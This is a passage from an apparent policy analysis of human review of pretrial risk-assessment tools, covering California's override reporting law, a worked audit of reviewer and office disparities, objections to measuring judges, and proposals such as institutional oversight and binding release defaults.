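The laws on human review described earlier do not require organizations to count overrides, but the California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) requires it for pretrial release. Agencies must publish how their risk tools score people and test the tools' accuracy and bias at least every three years. The legislature had earlier considered requiring tests every six months. Each year, the state's Judicial Council must also publish how often judges' decisions differed from each tool's recommendations and how many released people at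 each risk level returned to court.

This is a good start, but one override figure for each tool conceals almost everything an auditor would want to know. A stronger clause would require an agency to record for every case:

- the inputs, the score, the recommendation and the version of the system;
- the decision, the reason, the time spent and a code for the reviewer;
- the person's race and other characteristics that the law protects, kept off the reviewer's screen;
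- what happened afterwards.

The agency would publish harsh and lenient overrides separately for each group and office. An independent auditor would also see each reviewer's figures and compare decisions with outcomes.

California's experience suggests that building such records is difficult. The Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024) covers more than 1.4 million jail bookings, but only the 17 courts in a state-funded pilot program had the systems to take part. Four of their counties stopped supplying case-level data because of problems with case management and data collection, and Los Angeles suspended its reports in January 2023 while it upgraded its systems. The law calls for results by ZIP code, but about two-thirds of cases lacked one.

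In a report on bias, the Judicial Council of California (2023) recommended continuing to fund data collection. The state now spends $70 million a year on pretrial programs (Judicial Council of California, 2026), though that money covers running the programs as well as studying them.

### An audit of 1,000 cases

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 defendants the same score and recommends release for all of them. Four reviewers in two offices each decide 250 of the cases.

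| Reviewer | Office | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | East | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Brooks | East | 160 of 200 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Cole | West | 50 of 100 (50%) | 75 of 150 (50%) |
| Diaz | West | 50 of 100 (50%) | 75 of 150 (50%) |
| Total | | 420 of 600 (70%) | 220 of 400 (55%) |

The overall racial gap is 15 points. To explain it, the auditor first compares each reviewer's decisions about Black and white defendants. Only Brooks treats them differently. If Brooks had released Black defendants at the same 80% rate as white ones, ten more would have been released, and the overall release rate for Black defendants would have been 57.5% (230 of 400). Brooks's uneven treatment therefore accounts for 2.5 points of the gap.

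The other 12.5 points come from uneven adoption. The West office follows the recommendation much less often than the East office, and three-quarters of the Black defendants are in the West. If Cole and Diaz released 80% of each group, 150 more people would go home and the gap would fall to 2.5 points. An auditor who looked only for biased reviewers would find Brooks but miss the difference between the offices, which causes most of the gap.

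Brooks deserves a chance to explain before anyone concludes there is bias. With only 50 Black defendants, the margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 15 points. In a state with a hundred fair reviewers, chance alone could easily produce one difference this large. Brooks may also have known something relevant about these defendants, which is why reviewers need to record their reasons in the log.

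The audit so far can't show whether any of the overrides were right. The four reviewers released 640 people and jailed 360. If 96 of those released missed court or were rearrested, the other 544 releases were correct. But nobody observed what the 360 would have done if released. The reviewers' total number of correct decisions could be anywhere from 544, if none of the 360 would have missed court or been rearrested, to 904, if all of them would have. The reviewers did better than the tool only if more than 180 of the 360 would have missed court or been rearrested.

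Random assignment would provide part of the answer. Suppose the East office assigns cases randomly, and the auditor collects ten times as many cases. Adams releases 400 of 500 Black defendants, of whom 60 commit misconduct, and Brooks releases 300 of 500, of whom 40 do. Because the two reviewers saw similar defendants, the auditor can estimate that Brooks prevented 20 cases of misconduct by jailing 100 more people. The auditor still could not tell how the people both reviewers would have jailed would have behaved if released. Nor could the auditor compare East with West this way, because the two offices serve different people.

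The New York study shows what this kind of audit can find. The city's tool recommended release without bail or supervision for similar shares of each racial group. When it made that recommendation for people charged with violent felonies, judges followed it for 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants. After Goh and colleagues accounted for other differences between cases, the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 9. For nonviolent felonies, judges followed the recommendation in 72% of cases in the Bronx but about 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

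Goh and colleagues attribute much of the racial gap to judges giving too much weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the tool had already counted. They may be right, and RAND's study also found that judges penalized criminal history more than the tool did. But a judge who trusted the score and tolerated less risk would also release fewer people with records, because people with records tend to have worse scores. An auditor could better tell these explanations apart if New York's judges recorded whether they disagreed with the forecast or with the cut-off.

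### Objections to measuring reviewers

Judges may object that counting their overrides threatens their independence. This is a serious concern where judges face elections, because an opponent could advertise how many people a judge had released against the tool's recommendation. Such figures would probably make judges harsher during campaigns. A statute could reduce this risk by making court-level figures public and restricting each judge's figures to that judge and the auditor. Voters would lose a way to hold individual judges to account, but raw override counts would have misled them anyway.

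Reviewers and agencies can also game a log. A reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it or paste in the same reason every time, and an agency can rewrite its recommendations to match what staff already do. Automatic records of each version, surprise tests and outcome data make this harder. A minimum override rate would encourage more gaming. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, which gives reviewers a reason to disagree for show.

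*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the override rate with the tool's error rate, which makes the override rate more useful. Together, the two rates show the most errors a reviewer could have caught and the fewest the reviewer could have added. Auditors can make this comparison only if they have a reliable estimate of how often the tool is wrong.

The extra work seems manageable. New York City's judges made about 84,000 of these pretrial decisions a year. Two more minutes on each would add 2,800 hours, about what one and a half judges work in a year. Longer hearings and better case management systems would cost far more than the log.

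Privacy is a harder problem, since the log would combine race, criminal history and perhaps mental health. California's law bars the Judicial Council from giving individual records to outsiders unless there is a research contract and the records are anonymized. The council also doesn't publish figures that cover fewer than 30 people. That protects defendants, but it would hide the record of a rural judge who saw only ten Black defendants in a year. This is another reason to give a trusted auditor access to data that the public can't see.

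The most worrying objection is that reviewers who know they are being measured will simply agree with the tool. They will if the agency counts only the mistakes they introduce, because a reviewer who corrects 18 errors and causes 2 would then look worse than one who never overrides anything. An agency should therefore also count the errors that reviewers miss, including planted ones. Some good reviewers may still become too cautious about overriding the tool, but that is not always harmful, since most judges in the mid-Atlantic study would have made better decisions by agreeing with it more often.

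### Justify the system before using it

Green thinks all of this starts too late. Green proposes "institutional oversight," under which an agency could not use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions until it had shown that the algorithm was appropriate and that people could oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve.

The agency would first check whether a use crosses a "red line", meaning that it is unacceptable however accurate the system is. Green gives police facial recognition as a possible example. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision requires and whether rigorous, public tests show that the algorithm is reliable.

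| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable algorithm | A person decides, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | A person decides alone |
| Reliable algorithm | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | A person decides, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to test the combination. Researchers would start with laypeople in a laboratory, because those experiments are quick and harm no one, then repeat the tests with the professionals who would use the system. If the results were good enough to launch the system, the agency would keep tracking overrides afterward, including racial differences in them.

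Green's example of public approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and win a council vote before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded, as federal agencies already do for new regulations.

Green's strongest argument is that even a perfect reviewer can't fix a system that should not exist. Even if officers corrected every false match from a facial recognition system, the police could still use it to track people at a protest, and the review would make the system easier to defend. *Humanwashing* (2026) takes up Green's warning that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm. Green would require the leaders who chose the system to defend it themselves.

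One weakness of the proposal is that it requires testing the algorithm but not judges deciding alone, even though New York's judges made serious prediction mistakes without a score. Bail seems to need a good deal of discretion, so judges would keep deciding alone unless research showed that a tool improved their decisions. The PSA would probably have failed that test in Dane County. Laboratory results also may not carry over to real courts, and a city council can approve a bad system or reject a good one.

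A legislature could keep most of the benefits by allowing a limited trial with random assignment, as in Dane County, and having the permission expire unless legislators renew it after seeing the results. The trial would provide better evidence than a laboratory study, but some real defendants would bear the risk before anyone knew whether the system worked.

### Vary the discretion, or remove it

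Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every reviewer, because its effect depends on the reviewer's skill. They ask how to help weaker decision-makers learn from the best and, where that fails, how to constrain them. A court could let judges with proven skill override the tool freely, while requiring others to follow it or get a colleague's approval. In the mid-Atlantic city, this could in principle keep the best judges' corrections and prevent many of the other judges' mistakes.

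It is hard to prove which judges are skilled, since even the researchers could not reliably rank individual judges there. Two similar defendants could also have different chances of release on the same day because only one had a judge with full discretion. Angelova and colleagues suggest two less drastic options that would not require anyone to rank judges. The tool could include some of the information that skilled judges use, and judges could get regular feedback about the people they released who then missed court or were arrested.

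Binding defaults treat defendants more equally. A statute could require release for defendants who score below a cut-off unless the judge identifies a specific fact that the tool did not use and that makes flight or violence likely. Citing only "flight risk" would not be enough. The findings on Kentucky's automatic release program and those of Anwar and colleagues suggest that such a rule could greatly reduce detention with little or no increase in new arrests, though more people might miss court.

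A binding default is the best-supported way to change outcomes, but it transfers power from judges to whoever sets the cut-off. ICE halved its releases after changing its software's advice and scores, even though its officers could still disagree. A binding default should therefore apply only to release, and only the legislature should be able to change the cut-off. Jailing people automatically would deny them an individual hearing and make the tool's worst errors impossible to correct.

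### Refuse the algorithm

Some critics would keep risk scores out of detention decisions entirely. Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* argues that the scores don't measure what a judge needs to know. Before detaining someone, a judge has to decide whether any conditions of release, such as supervision or support services, could make the risk acceptable, but a score estimates the risk without accounting for those conditions. Someone with a high score might reliably come to court if given a text reminder and a bus pass, and a reviewer couldn't learn that from the score.

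Others object to the tools themselves. Green reports that a coalition of 62 civil society groups asked the EU to set red lines for several uses of AI, including risk assessment in criminal justice. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a more accurate forecast of arrests will reproduce that injustice more closely.

But judges in a court that bans scores still predict risk. They may rely on the same arrest records and give them even more weight than a tool does, without leaving a forecast for an auditor to check. Upturn's argument is also much stronger against using scores to detain people than against using them to release people. If a score shows that someone is likely to return to court without any help, adding supervision or a bus pass is unlikely to change that, so the judge has little reason to ignore a score that supports release.
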